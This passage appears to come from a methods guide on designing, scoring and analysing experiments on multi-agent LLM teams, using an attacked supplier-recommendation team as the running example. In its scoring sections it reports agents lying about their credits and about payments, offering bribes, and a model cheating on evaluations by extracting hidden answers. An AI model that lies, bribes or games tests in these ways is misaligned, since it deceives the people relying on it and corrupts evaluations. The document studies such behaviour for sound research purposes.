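The second experiment used paired starts. Otterson generated five sets of initial tests for each of the four programs and saved each set along with a list of the mutants it had missed. Each of these 20 starts then continued in three ways: with no critic, with Claude as critic and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as critic. The three continuations of each start began from identical files, so differences between the initial tests could not explain differences between the arms.

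On average, the Claude critic killed 78% of the mutants that the initial tests had missed (95% interval 59% to 94%). Program averages ranged from 50% to 99%. The continuations could only add tests, so the estimate could not have been negative, and only its size is informative. The interval is rough because it comes from only four programs.

Pairing helps most when starts vary a lot. For another program, every initial set used in the analysis killed exactly 12 of 22 mutants, so pairing removed almost no noise. The first experiment's comparison of the two critics was inconclusive (p = 0.0625). In the second, the GPT critic killed an average of 17.8 percentage points more of the surviving mutants than the Claude critic (3.9 to 34.7). Otterson doesn't attribute the clearer result to pairing alone, because the second experiment also used five starts per program instead of one run per arm.

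The simplest way to pair runs of the supplier team is to start each arm from the same scenario, with the same documents and an empty notes file. Pairing reduces the number of runs needed more when results from the same scenario correlate strongly across arms. If that correlation is 0.24, the value the earlier calculations used for repeats of a scenario within one arm, detecting the 15-point difference takes about 178 runs per arm instead of 233.

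The experimenter could also save a run just after the planner has divided up the job, before the compromised worker has done anything, and continue a clean copy and an attacked copy from there. This removes chance differences in the plan. Sharing one plan between the team of equals and the coordinated team is riskier, because a coordinator may write better plans, and a shared plan would exclude that part of its total effect.

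Paired runs can still differ by chance after the copies separate. Some providers offer no random seed or ignore the one they receive, and then each continuation samples its own tokens. Suppose two arms each succeed in 60% of continuations from a certain start. One will succeed and the other fail in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of pairs, purely by chance. A single pair is therefore almost no evidence of which arm is better from that start. An average over many starts is still sound, but an experimenter who wants the effect for one particular start has to continue each arm from it many times. All continuations of a start should also be run in the same block, because otherwise the model may change between them.

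### Freezing the plan and logging the runs

A random schedule helps only if the experimenter follows it. Someone who sees the first results might fix a prompt halfway through, skip a slow scenario or repeat a disappointing run. Shao and colleagues built software to prevent this. Their study had 92 task instances, each attempted once with the hint, once with the uninformative message and once with neither, for 276 runs per model.

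Before the first run, the researchers wrote a manifest, a file that listed every planned run with its task, model, settings, limits and arm, and the order of execution. They protected the scaffold settings and the two messages with digests, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if even one character of the file changes. After a review, they approved the manifest and a specific version of the source code. From then on, the software executed the runs in the stored order and stopped if a digest no longer matched.

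The software recorded each run's preparation, execution and evaluation in an append-only ledger, where entries can be added but not changed. An interrupted batch could resume at the right place, and nobody could overwrite a crashed run with a successful one. Shao and colleagues also used the same manifest for both Gemini models, which made the comparison more convincing because the tasks, messages and order were the same.

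A fixed order stops the experimenter from choosing what to run next, but it doesn't protect against changes in the model unless it is also random within short blocks. Digests can't reveal these changes, because they cover only files the experimenter controls. For the supplier team, each ledger entry should therefore include the arm, the attempt number, the start time, the model identifier the provider returned and the reason the run ended.

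Freezing too early is expensive. In Otterson's first experiment, the runs that counted cost $4.23, but the total was $11.05 including runs thrown out because of software faults. Partway through, Otterson added a rehearsal that ran the testing software without calling a model, which caught several of these faults for free. The supplier experiment could begin with a similar rehearsal, using prepared replies in place of the five agents, then run the pilot and freeze everything only after both.

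### Crashed and missing runs

Some runs will fail to finish however well the rehearsal goes. An attack can cause a run not to finish, so deleting unfinished runs may distort the results, even though those runs produced no recommendation. Suppose the false delivery record sometimes makes the coordinator keep exchanging messages with the compromised worker until the run times out. The table shows 100 attacked runs of each arrangement.

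| Arrangement | Acceptable supplier | Unacceptable supplier | Timed out | Success rate, all runs | Success rate without time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals | 60 | 38 | 2 | 60% | 61% |
| Coordinator | 70 | 10 | 20 | 70% | 88% |

In this example, clean runs never time out and succeed 90% and 85% of the time, as before. If the experimenter excludes timed-out runs, the coordinated team does slightly better under attack than in clean runs, and its advantage over the equals in the difference of losses grows from 15 points to 31. Repeating each timed-out run until it finishes creates the same bias, because the repeats succeed at the same 88% rate as the other finished runs.

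In Otterson's first experiment, for example, the software cut off Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens without reporting it, then rejected the incomplete tests and recorded no kills. The GPT critic wrote much shorter replies and had no such limit. In the original analysis, the GPT critic killed 217 mutants that the Claude critic missed, and the Claude critic killed none that the GPT critic missed (p < 10⁻⁶⁴). Otterson fixed the fault and reran the affected parts. For one program, the gap of 32 mutants disappeared. The other 185 mutants belonged to a program whose rerun kept failing, so that program was left out of the comparison. The corrected total was five to zero.

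Shao and colleagues separate infrastructure failures, in which the experimental software breaks, from task failures, in which the agent works normally but doesn't complete the task. They count task failures as results. They keep infrastructure failures in the ledger without a result and don't rerun them. This distinction makes sense as long as the cause of the failure is unrelated to the arm. A provider's outage is an infrastructure failure, while a team that talks until it runs out of time has failed at its task. Someone who can't see the arm or the recommendation should classify the unclear cases.

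The number of failed runs in each arm is also worth checking. In the Gemini 2.5 Flash study, seven runs ended with the same software error: five with the uninformative message, two with no message and none with the hint. If the error was equally likely in every arm, there was about a 6% chance that none of the seven would be in the hint arm. That is slightly suspicious, so Shao and colleagues also calculated the hint's benefit under two assumptions about the five missing runs with the uninformative message. The benefit would be 28 percentage points if all five had found the information and 34 if all five had missed it, so the missing runs could hardly have changed the conclusion.

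Such bounds are informative only when few runs are missing. In the supplier example, treating the time-outs as unknown would put the coordinator's advantage in attacked runs between 8 and 30 points. Counting them as failures gives an advantage of 10 points, which is the right figure for a company that needs a recommendation by the deadline.

The original plan for the Gemini 2.5 study didn't specify what to do with runs that broke partway through. Shao and colleagues decided, before looking at any results, to exclude them. They reported the change and put the rule in the plan for the second model. Otterson had rules for both of the failures that occurred in the second experiment, and applied them without regard to how many mutants the tests had killed. Before each continuation, the software checked that the saved tests still gave their original result. One check failed because a test behaved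 inconsistently, so Otterson retired that start with all its continuations and drew a new one. The other failure was an outside time-out that stopped a run partway through, and Otterson gave that run the one repeat the rules allowed.

If the provider's status page or the server log confirms an outage, it is better to repeat the whole block once than to restart only the run that lost its server, as the plan for the supplier team does now. Repeating the block keeps all four runs close together in time. If the repeat fails for the same reason, the block counts as missing. A run that stops for any other reason, including a time-out, a crash in an agent's tools or a reply that hits the length limit, counts as a failure of the team.

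## Scoring the outcomes

A run produces files, logs and messages, and someone has to judge from these whether it was a success or a failure. If scoring errors are more common in one arm than in another, they can create a false difference between the arms or hide a real one, even if the experimenter carefully matched the teams and shuffled the runs.

### Choosing what to measure

The supplier team's main outcome is easy to score because software can compare the supplier in the final recommendation with a list of acceptable ones. Other outcomes, such as whether an agent lied, are harder to score. The table ranks five kinds of evidence from easiest to hardest to check.

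| Evidence | Example from the supplier team | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Changed system state | The supplier named in the final recommendation | Something may alter the file before scoring |
| Ledger entry | The time at which the reviewer released the recommendation | The software logs only some events |
| Tool call | The drafter opens the false delivery record | A call can fail or have no effect |
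| Agent's report | The reviewer claims to have checked the delivery data | The agent may be mistaken or lying |
| Judge's reading | A language model decides whether the draft relied on the false record | The judge may make more mistakes in one arm |

The choice of which record to score can change the result. In the mixed town of *Emergence World*, an agent called Genome tried to send a credit, but the transfer failed because Genome had too little money. Two seconds later, Genome announced that it had sent the credit. Scoring by messages would count a payment, scoring by tool calls would count an attempt, and scoring by the ledger would count no transfer.

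Akkil and colleagues found a similar gap between attempted and completed corruption. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but only two vote trades and no bribes went through across all five worlds. Researchers can better measure what agents are willing to do by counting offers, and harm by counting completed trades.

### A faulty checker

Even a check of the system's state can be unreliable. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited the scoring of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers by changing records in a database. The checker resets the database, carries out a reference solution and compares the result with the state the agent left, but it doesn't restore the agent's state afterwards.

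This is harmless in the benchmark's own software, which uses the checker's first result. But Chen's software scored each run again after it had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution, so an agent that changed nothing in the database and said goodbye would pass the database check.

The fault affected 4,320 recorded runs. Chen couldn't regenerate them, so he replayed every tool call on a clean database, and all 33,402 tool responses matched the originals. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and overall success, which also depends on what the agent tells the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

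| Agent | Success with the fault | Corrected success | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 33.6 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 24.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 24.0 points |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 33.1 points |

The fault was the same for every agent, but because it turned failures into passes, agents that failed more often tended to gain more. DeepSeek went from negligibly ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus to 8.8 points behind it (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6). The two leading Qwen models are still too close to rank.

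Chen also planted seven kinds of defect in checkers to see whether eight tests would catch them. The tests caught 54 of the 57 planted defects that measurably changed a checker's behaviour. The three they missed were all of one kind, in which the checker hides its own errors. Chen designed both the defects and the tests, so the tests may do worse on faults nobody has thought of.

Some of these tests take little enough work to include in any experiment. For the supplier team, a run with no recommendation must fail, a run that recommends a known acceptable supplier must pass, and scoring a finished run twice must give the same result.

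### Auditing flags for deception

*Emergence World* has no tool labelled "lie", so Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions and flag deception. They then checked each flag against the credit ledger and other records.

| World | Flags | Not deception | Impossible to check | Confirmed deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 0 | 0 | 18, plus 11 set aside |
| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
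| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In most of the confirmed cases, an agent told others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, while the ledger showed that it had money. The 11 flags set aside in the Claude world came from two declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would respond. Whether to count those flags depends on the definition used.

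The worlds rank the same before and after the audit, but the gaps between them change a lot. Claude's lead over the mixed world grows from one flag to six confirmed cases, or to 17 with the experiments included. Gemini's lead over Grok shrinks from eight flags to one case.

Other reasonable rules change the ranking. If only false pleas of poverty count, Grok has four and Gemini three, so they swap places. If the experiments don't count and all nine uncheckable claims in the mixed world were lies, the mixed world would have 21 and overtake Claude, which has 18. The length of the runs also matters, because the Grok agents died within about four days. Their four confirmed cases come to about one a day, close to Claude's rate of 18 in 15 days.

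The judge's mistakes also depended on the world. It often flagged true reports of theft and arson as fabricated. It couldn't make this mistake in the Claude world, where no agent committed either crime. The audit is also biased, because it can confirm a lie about money but not a vague boast about having rewritten the ledger. Worlds whose agents lied about money therefore have more confirmed cases.

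Even the 18 confirmed cases in the Claude world overstate the evidence. One false plea sent to five agents counts as five flags, and Akkil and colleagues estimate that Claude's 29 flags came from about six episodes. (Their breakdown by model in the mixed world also has an error, since it attributes ten confirmed cases to Gemini agents and three to Grok agents, out of a total of 12.)

The largest uncertainty is how many lies the judge missed. It was given at most 300 characters of detail per action, and up to 200 actions in each of the Claude and Grok worlds counted as honest by default because of failed calls. It may also have missed more lies in the Gemini world, whose agents ran on a related model. If it caught 90% of the lies in the Claude world but only 30% in the Gemini world, the true totals would be 20 and about 17.

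A random sample of unflagged actions would have to be large to show whether many lies were missed. Finding no lies in 500 actions rules out only rates above about 0.6%, and a rate of 0.6% would still mean about 85 missed lies in a world of average size. Searching for every message that states a balance and comparing it with the ledger would be a better method, and it wouldn't need a judge.

### How a judge's errors distort robustness

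Suppose that the supplier team writes long reports and no list of acceptable suppliers exists, so a judge has to decide whether each recommendation is sound. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of sound recommendations that it passes. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of unsound ones that it fails. If the true success rate is θ, the share the judge passes is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

If a team's error rates are the same in clean and attacked runs, subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

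measured loss = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true loss

The factor in brackets, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information. A judge that makes more mistakes about one team will therefore make that team look more robust.

For example, suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 95% for both arrangements, but a specificity of 90% for the equals and 60% for the coordinated team, because the team's tidy summaries make bad recommendations look well checked. J is then 0.85 for the equals and 0.55 for the coordinated team. If both truly lose 30 points under attack, the measured losses are 25.5 and 16.5 points, so the coordinator appears to reduce the loss by nine points when it has no effect. Judging errors can also hide a real benefit. If the true losses are 30 points for the equals and 15 for the coordinated team, and the J values are 0.45 and 0.90 respectively, both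 measured losses are 13.5 points.

Differences this large do occur. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark answers to biology questions. J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B.

Attacks can also change a judge's accuracy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with human labels on the output of four models under five attacks, and found that accuracy varied with both the attack and the model. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, generates up to 10,000 responses to a request and selects the one a judge rates most harmful, which can be the judge's mistake rather than a real success. People labelled only responses that a first judge had already flagged, so the paper's claim that judges do little better than a coin toss applies to a hard sample, and the study can't show how many harmful responses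 the first judge missed.

### Blinding and correction

The first remedy is to keep the scorer, human or model, from knowing which arm each recommendation came from. The scorer should receive the supplier team's recommendations in random order, without agents' names or any mention of a coordinator. Final recommendations are much easier to disguise than full transcripts, in which the path of the messages reveals how the agents were arranged.

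Chen used a judge from a different model family to test a rule for spotting runs in which an agent had stopped making progress. The simulated customer wrote in English in one arm and Chinese in the other, so the judge saw placeholders instead of the customer's messages. This blinding was incomplete because the agent's own replies often revealed the language. The judge agreed with the rule on 98.6% of cases in the English arm and 97.9% in the Chinese arm. Reporting agreement separately for each arm is good practice.

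The judge should be unrelated to the attacker's and defenders' models, because it may be lenient towards a related model's style or share its blind spots. An adaptive attacker shouldn't receive the final judge's verdicts, since it could learn to produce text that fools the judge without the attack succeeding.

Neither precaution guarantees equal error rates, so people should check a random sample of runs by hand in every arm, both clean and attacked. The sample has to include runs the judge passed and runs it failed. With these labels, the experimenter can estimate q₁ and q₀ and solve the earlier equation for the true success rate:

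θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

If the judge passes 78.5% of the coordinated team's attacked runs, the corrected rate is (0.785 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.385 / 0.55 = 70%.

Using one arm's error rates for both can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the true losses are 30 points for the team of equals and 15 for the team with a coordinator, so the coordinator reduces the loss by 15 points. The estimated reduction is 17.3 points from the judge's raw verdicts, but 20.3 if the experimenter measures the error rates only on the equals and applies them to both teams. In Fiedler's biology test, a correction with shared error rates gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction.

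Correction also makes the estimate less precise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes the uncertainty in the hand-checked sample. For 233 attacked runs of the coordinated team, with 50 sound and 50 unsound recommendations checked by hand, the standard error of the success rate is 7.3 points, compared with 3.0 for a perfect judge. The 932 runs planned for the supplier experiment would therefore be far too few with this judge.

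Rates of rare outcomes are especially hard to correct for judge error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same formula with a judge that wrongly flagged 3.2% of negative cases. Whenever the judge flagged less than 3.2% of a group, the corrected rate came out negative and was set to zero. If only one message in a thousand is a lie, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of honest messages will raise about ten false alarms for every lie.

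### Measures that mix causes

An accurate score can still combine effects with different causes. Studies of group pressure often count how many agents change their answers after seeing other agents' responses, but some would have changed anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o, an older model, and kept 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again under each of three conditions.

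| What the agent saw before answering again | Share that changed their answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the other agents | 37.0% |
| The others' answers | 46.9% |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

Seeing others' answers raised the rate by only about ten points, but without the first condition, a researcher might attribute the whole 46.9% to their influence.

Hao and colleagues also classified the 2,436 changes agents made after seeing the others' answers. In 55.1% of them, the agent also changed its answer to the same question when it didn't see the others' answers. In 39.4%, the agent kept its answer when it didn't see the others' answers but adopted another agent's answer when it did. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. In the remaining 5.5%, the agent switched to an answer no other agent had given.

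We can't tell from these shares what caused each change. An agent that kept its answer on one solo attempt might have changed it on the next, so some apparent conformity is probably instability. On another benchmark, identical first-round calls gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. The ten-point difference avoids this problem because chance changes affect both conditions.

The solo condition also needs the same instructions as the others. In a separate test, 8.8% of answers changed when the agent was asked to answer again and 16.7% when it was asked to reconsider. Solo rates vary even more between models, from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus, so raw rates are a poor way to compare models' susceptibility to pressure.

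Conformity is not always harmful, either. Of the 960 cases of strict conformity, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. When Hao and colleagues told the agents most likely to conform to think independently, harmful and helpful changes both became less common, with no detectable gain in accuracy. A defence for the supplier team could also reduce conformity without improving any of its recommendations.

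Cheating creates a similar problem, because a high score may reflect a model's ability to do the task or its ability to exploit the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

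The supplier experiment needs a rule, set before the first run, for scoring runs in which an agent cheats. If an agent finds the list of acceptable suppliers on the test server, the recommendation may be correct even though the team never dealt with the false delivery record. Counting that run as a success would make the team look more robust to the attack, and dropping it could bias the comparison, just as dropping timed-out runs could. It is better to count it as a failure and publish the number of such runs in each arm, so readers can see how much the rule affects the results.

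## Analysing the results and the differences between models

Each run of the supplier experiment is scored 1 if the team recommended an acceptable supplier and 0 if it didn't. The simplest valid analysis compares these scores between arms and ignores everything else in the logs. More elaborate methods help when runs share scenarios or when an experiment covers several language models, but they need more assumptions, and several of them give badly misleading results when there are only a few groups.

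### Shuffling the labels

An exact permutation test measures how often chance alone would separate two arms as widely as the data do. Part of the conversation experiment by Zheng and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. In the Riverton scenario without memory software, the three runs with briefs and conversation had average personality drifts of 1.500, 1.563 and 2.500. The three runs with neither had 0.500, 1.063 and 1.125. The test has four steps:

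1. Subtract one arm's average from the other's. Here this gives 1.854 − 0.896 = 0.958.
2. List every way of dividing the six runs into two groups of three. There are 20.
3. Calculate the difference between the group averages for each division.
4. Count the divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction, and divide by the total.

Only the real division and the one with the two labels swapped reach 0.958, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. If the treatment did nothing, each run would have had the same result under either label, and random assignment would have made all 20 divisions equally likely.

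The two arms don't overlap, but the difference between them isn't significant at the 5% level. No difference can be with only three runs per arm, because there are too few ways to divide six runs into two groups of three.

| Runs in each arm | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 and 5 | 1,287 | 0.0008 |

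The last row describes Zheng and colleagues' main comparison. The arms are unequal in size, so exchanging them does not produce another valid division, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,287. In Riverton, five divisions were at least as extreme as the real one, counting the real one itself, which gives p = 0.0039. Two of the five give the same difference because one run in each arm had exactly the same drift, so swapping those runs changes nothing. The other three are at least as extreme in the opposite direction.

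Hundreds of runs can be divided in far too many ways to list, so software draws perhaps 10,000 random shuffles instead. It counts the real division as one of them, which keeps the p-value above zero.

### Paired runs and McNemar's test

Every scenario in the supplier experiment goes through both arrangements, so the analyst can compare them scenario by scenario. Suppose that 50 attacked scenarios turn out like this:

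| | Coordinator succeeds | Coordinator fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Equals succeed** | 28 | 2 |
| **Equals fail** | 10 | 10 |

The coordinated team succeeds in 76% of scenarios and the equals in 60%. McNemar's exact test sets aside the 38 scenarios in which both arrangements had the same result, since these favour neither. It uses only the 12 discordant pairs, of which ten favour the coordinator and two favour the equals. If the arrangement made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of ten or more heads in 12 tosses is

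(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 1.9%

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.039. Ignoring the pairing and comparing 76% with 60% as if they came from different scenarios would give a p-value of about 0.09. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend an approximate version of McNemar's test, which gives 0.043 here. The exact version is just as easy to run and is safer when there are few discordant pairs.

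The coin-toss argument requires independent pairs. In Otterson's first analysis, the 217 mutants that only one critic killed were not independent, because they all came from two programs with one run per arm. That leaves two independent units, which are too few for any valid test to produce a tiny p-value.

McNemar's test on attacked runs shows which arrangement performs better under attack. To compare robustness, the analyst can calculate one number for each scenario:

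d = (equals clean − equals attacked) − (coordinator clean − coordinator attacked)

If the equals succeed without the attack and fail with it, while the coordinated team succeeds both times, d is 1. The average of d over all scenarios is the difference between the two losses, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of the number of scenarios. With 233 scenarios and the modest correlation between arms assumed earlier, an estimate of 15 points would have a 95% interval of about 6 to 24 points.

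A permutation test is also possible, since swapping the two arrangements within a scenario reverses the sign of d. However, the test is exact only for the hypothesis that the arrangement changes nothing at all. A coordinator that lowered performance by five points both with and without an attack would make that hypothesis false without affecting robustness, so the average and its standard error are the better choice when there are many scenarios.

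*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the starting point for most recent work on this subject, and one of its main recommendations is to analyse differences within pairs. It treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and shows that pairing removes noise whenever the same questions are hard for both systems. In one example, where the scores of two language models have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

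### A mixed model for success

One number per scenario is no longer enough if the analyst wants to know where the variation comes from, or if some scenarios have more runs than others. Suppose that each purchasing request now covers four items, so a run produces four recommendations, and that the experimenter runs each request several times in every arm. Recommendations are then nested in runs, and runs in scenarios. A mixed model describes all the levels at once:

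log odds of success = β₀ + β₁C + β₂A + β₃(C × A) + u + v

C is 1 when the agents work under a coordinator and 0 when they work as equals. A is 1 with the attack and 0 without it. Each scenario has its own value of u, and each run has its own value of v. Both are random terms, meaning the model treats the values of each as draws from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero and estimates its width. The table shows what each term measures, with values calculated from the invented success rates.

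| Term | Question it answers | Log odds | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ | How well do the equals do without an attack? | 2.20 | 90 |
| β₁ | What does the coordinator change when nobody attacks? | −0.46 | −5 |
| β₂ | How much does the attack hurt the equals? | −1.79 | −30 |
| β₃ | How much less does it hurt the coordinated team? | +0.90 | +15 |
| u | How much do scenarios differ in difficulty? | a variance | a variance |
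| v | How much do runs of one scenario differ? | a variance | a variance |

The interaction term, β₃, answers the experiment's main question. The attack multiplies the odds of success by 0.17 among equals and by 0.41 under the coordinator. The second factor is about 2.5 times the first, and 0.90 is the logarithm of that ratio. To get back to percentage points, which is the scale the plan specified, the analyst uses the fitted model to predict all four success rates for every scenario, averages them and subtracts. (With real data the log-odds values would be slightly further from zero than in the table, because they describe a scenario of typical difficulty instead of an average over easy and hard ones.)

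In R, a free statistics program, the formula for this model is `success ~ coordinator * attack + (1 | scenario) + (1 | run)`. The original supplier experiment has only one recommendation per run, so the analyst can't separate variation between runs from variation within them and should leave out the run term. With repeated scenarios, the analyst should also let β₃ vary between scenarios. Otherwise the model assumes that the coordinator helps equally in every scenario, and the standard error of β₃ is likely to be too small.

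Leaving out a random term can also waste information. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small, older language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. The first analysis had a random term for the subject but none for the question, and it gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two models, close to the value without pairing. Adding a term for each question reduced the standard error to 0.0130. The scenario term serves the same purpose in the supplier experiment.

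The random terms can be informative in themselves. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends mixed models because they break down the variance and estimate how difficult each question is. NIST's summary describes results for 22 language models, a set of which averaged about 83% on both a task about tables of data and a task about logical fallacies. Scores varied more from question to question on the tables, while answers to the same question varied more between attempts on the fallacies. Similarly, two attacks on the supplier team could have equal success rates even if one always worked in a few scenarios and the other worked occasionally in all of them. A builder could look for what those few scenarios have in common, but would need a different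 defence against the second attack.

### What goes wrong with few groups

A mixed model estimates the variance between scenarios from the scenarios in the data. With only three scenarios, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate. Software can also estimate the variance as exactly zero and then analyse the data as if there were no groups. This happened in a first version of a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, even though the simulated data did contain groups.

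Clustered standard errors need fewer assumptions. The analyst adds up the results' deviations from the overall average within each group, squares each group's total and sums the squares. Taking the square root of this sum and then dividing by the number of results gives the standard error. Suppose five runs of an easy scenario are each 0.3 above average. They contribute 5 × 0.3² = 0.45 to the sum if treated as independent, but (5 × 0.3)² = 2.25 if treated as a group. Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic's models on three tests. Clustering made the standard error three times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on another reading test.

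A cluster bootstrap draws whole groups at random with replacement, recalculates the result thousands of times and uses the spread as a measure of uncertainty. The groups have to match the structure of the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question, so its analysis resamples questions and keeps each question's paraphrases together. For the supplier team, the equivalent is to resample scenarios and keep all of each scenario's runs together.

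Both methods estimate the differences between groups only from the groups in the data. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how well the cluster bootstrap works by repeatedly drawing small tests from two large benchmarks, one of maths problems made from templates and the other of coding tasks from software projects. A 95% interval should contain the true score in 95% of draws.

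| Small test | Number of groups | Share of intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | 50 templates | 97% |
| 100 maths problems | 20 templates | 93% |
| 100 maths problems | 10 templates | 85% |
| 40 coding tasks | 8 projects | 91% |
| 40 coding tasks | 4 projects | 82% |
| 40 coding tasks | 2 projects | 53% |
| 40 coding tasks | 1 project | 0% |

Ignoring the groups was even worse for the maths problems, where intervals based on ten templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu names some corrections that help when there are few groups, but they don't help with a single project, because there is no variation between projects to measure. Qiu instead estimates the correlation within groups from separate data, such as a pilot or earlier results on the same benchmark, and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. The widened intervals had coverage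 of between 93% and 98% for average scores, but as low as 76% when the score was whether any of 16 attempts succeeded. Studies that count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works may have the same problem.

With small samples, the usual 95% confidence interval (the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) is unreliable even when the data are not grouped. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and a known true score. The interval contained that score less than 95% of the time at every size, and even with 100 questions it did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when every run has the same result. If a team succeeds in all ten runs, it gives 100% plus or minus zero, while the Wilson interval, which the paper recommends for single success rates, gives 72% to 100%. In a simulation with grouped data,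 clustered standard errors also gave poor coverage when samples were small.

Zheng and colleagues' data show the same problem with the bootstrap. They later compared eight runs with conversation and five without for each of several more models. For GPT-4.1-mini in the Greenfield scenario, the bootstrap interval for the effect was 0.01 to 0.22, which excludes zero, but the exact permutation test gave p = 0.11. The two methods also gave conflicting results for Llama-4-Scout in that scenario. With so few runs, it is safer to rely on the permutation test.

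A Bayesian hierarchical model has the same layers as a mixed model but adds a prior, which sets how plausible different values are before the data come in. The prior can keep the estimated variance between groups from collapsing to zero, and the model can combine information from many small groups. The UK's AI Security Institute built its HiBayES framework on these models because evaluation data often has several levels (repeated attempts within questions, questions within domains) that conventional analyses leave out. HiBayES is meant for very small datasets, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The drawback is that the results depend more on the prior when there is less data.

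If the supplier experiment has 233 scenarios, all these methods should give similar intervals, and the analyst can report the one from the simplest method. If the intervals differ sharply, there are probably too few groups, and the paper should give the results from more than one method. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, runs paired and clustered comparisons directly on the output of common evaluation software.

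### These models or models in general

Results are also grouped by language model, and most studies include only a few models. Suppose the experimenter repeats the supplier experiment on three models. The coordinator reduces the loss by 20 points with the first, 10 with the second and 3 with the third, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points.

If the question is how much a coordinator helps on average with these three models, the models are fixed and the only uncertainty comes from the runs and scenarios. The average is 11 points with a standard error of 5/√3 = 2.9. The 95% interval is therefore about 5 to 17, so the coordinator clearly helps on average.

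A claim that coordinators make language-model teams more robust is about models nobody tested. The three models then serve as a sample, and the uncertainty depends on how much they differ from one another. The standard deviation of 20, 10 and 3 is 8.5, so the standard error of the average is 8.5/√3 = 4.9. Because three numbers give such a poor estimate of a standard deviation, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96:

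11 ± 4.30 × 4.9 ≈ −10 to 32

The data support a clear claim about these three models, but they therefore can't rule out that coordinators are harmful on average across models. If the models really do differ this much, more runs would hardly help, whereas testing eight models with the same spread would give an interval of 4 to 18. The effect for a single new model is even harder to predict, with a 95% range of about −31 to 53 based on these three results.

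A Bayesian analysis can give a narrower interval, but with three models much of the precision comes from the prior. If the prior gives a 5% chance that the standard deviation between models is above 10 points, the interval for the average is about 2 to 20. If the prior instead gives a 5% chance that it is above 20 points, the interval is −2 to 24, which includes zero.

Keller and colleagues make the same distinction for test questions. They define benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the questions in a test, and generalised accuracy as its performance on the wider set of similar questions. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

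Treating the tested models as a sample also assumes that they are independent draws, which they rarely are. Several may come from one developer, with similar training data and methods. Mandujano Reyes's six models come from only three families: three are versions of Mistral, two of Yi and one of Qwen. In *TAMAS*, the central orchestrator was safer with eight of the ten models, and both exceptions were Gemini models. If models in a family tend to behave alike, those exceptions may amount to one independent observation. A cautious analyst would average the effects within each family and then count families, although this leaves even fewer groups.

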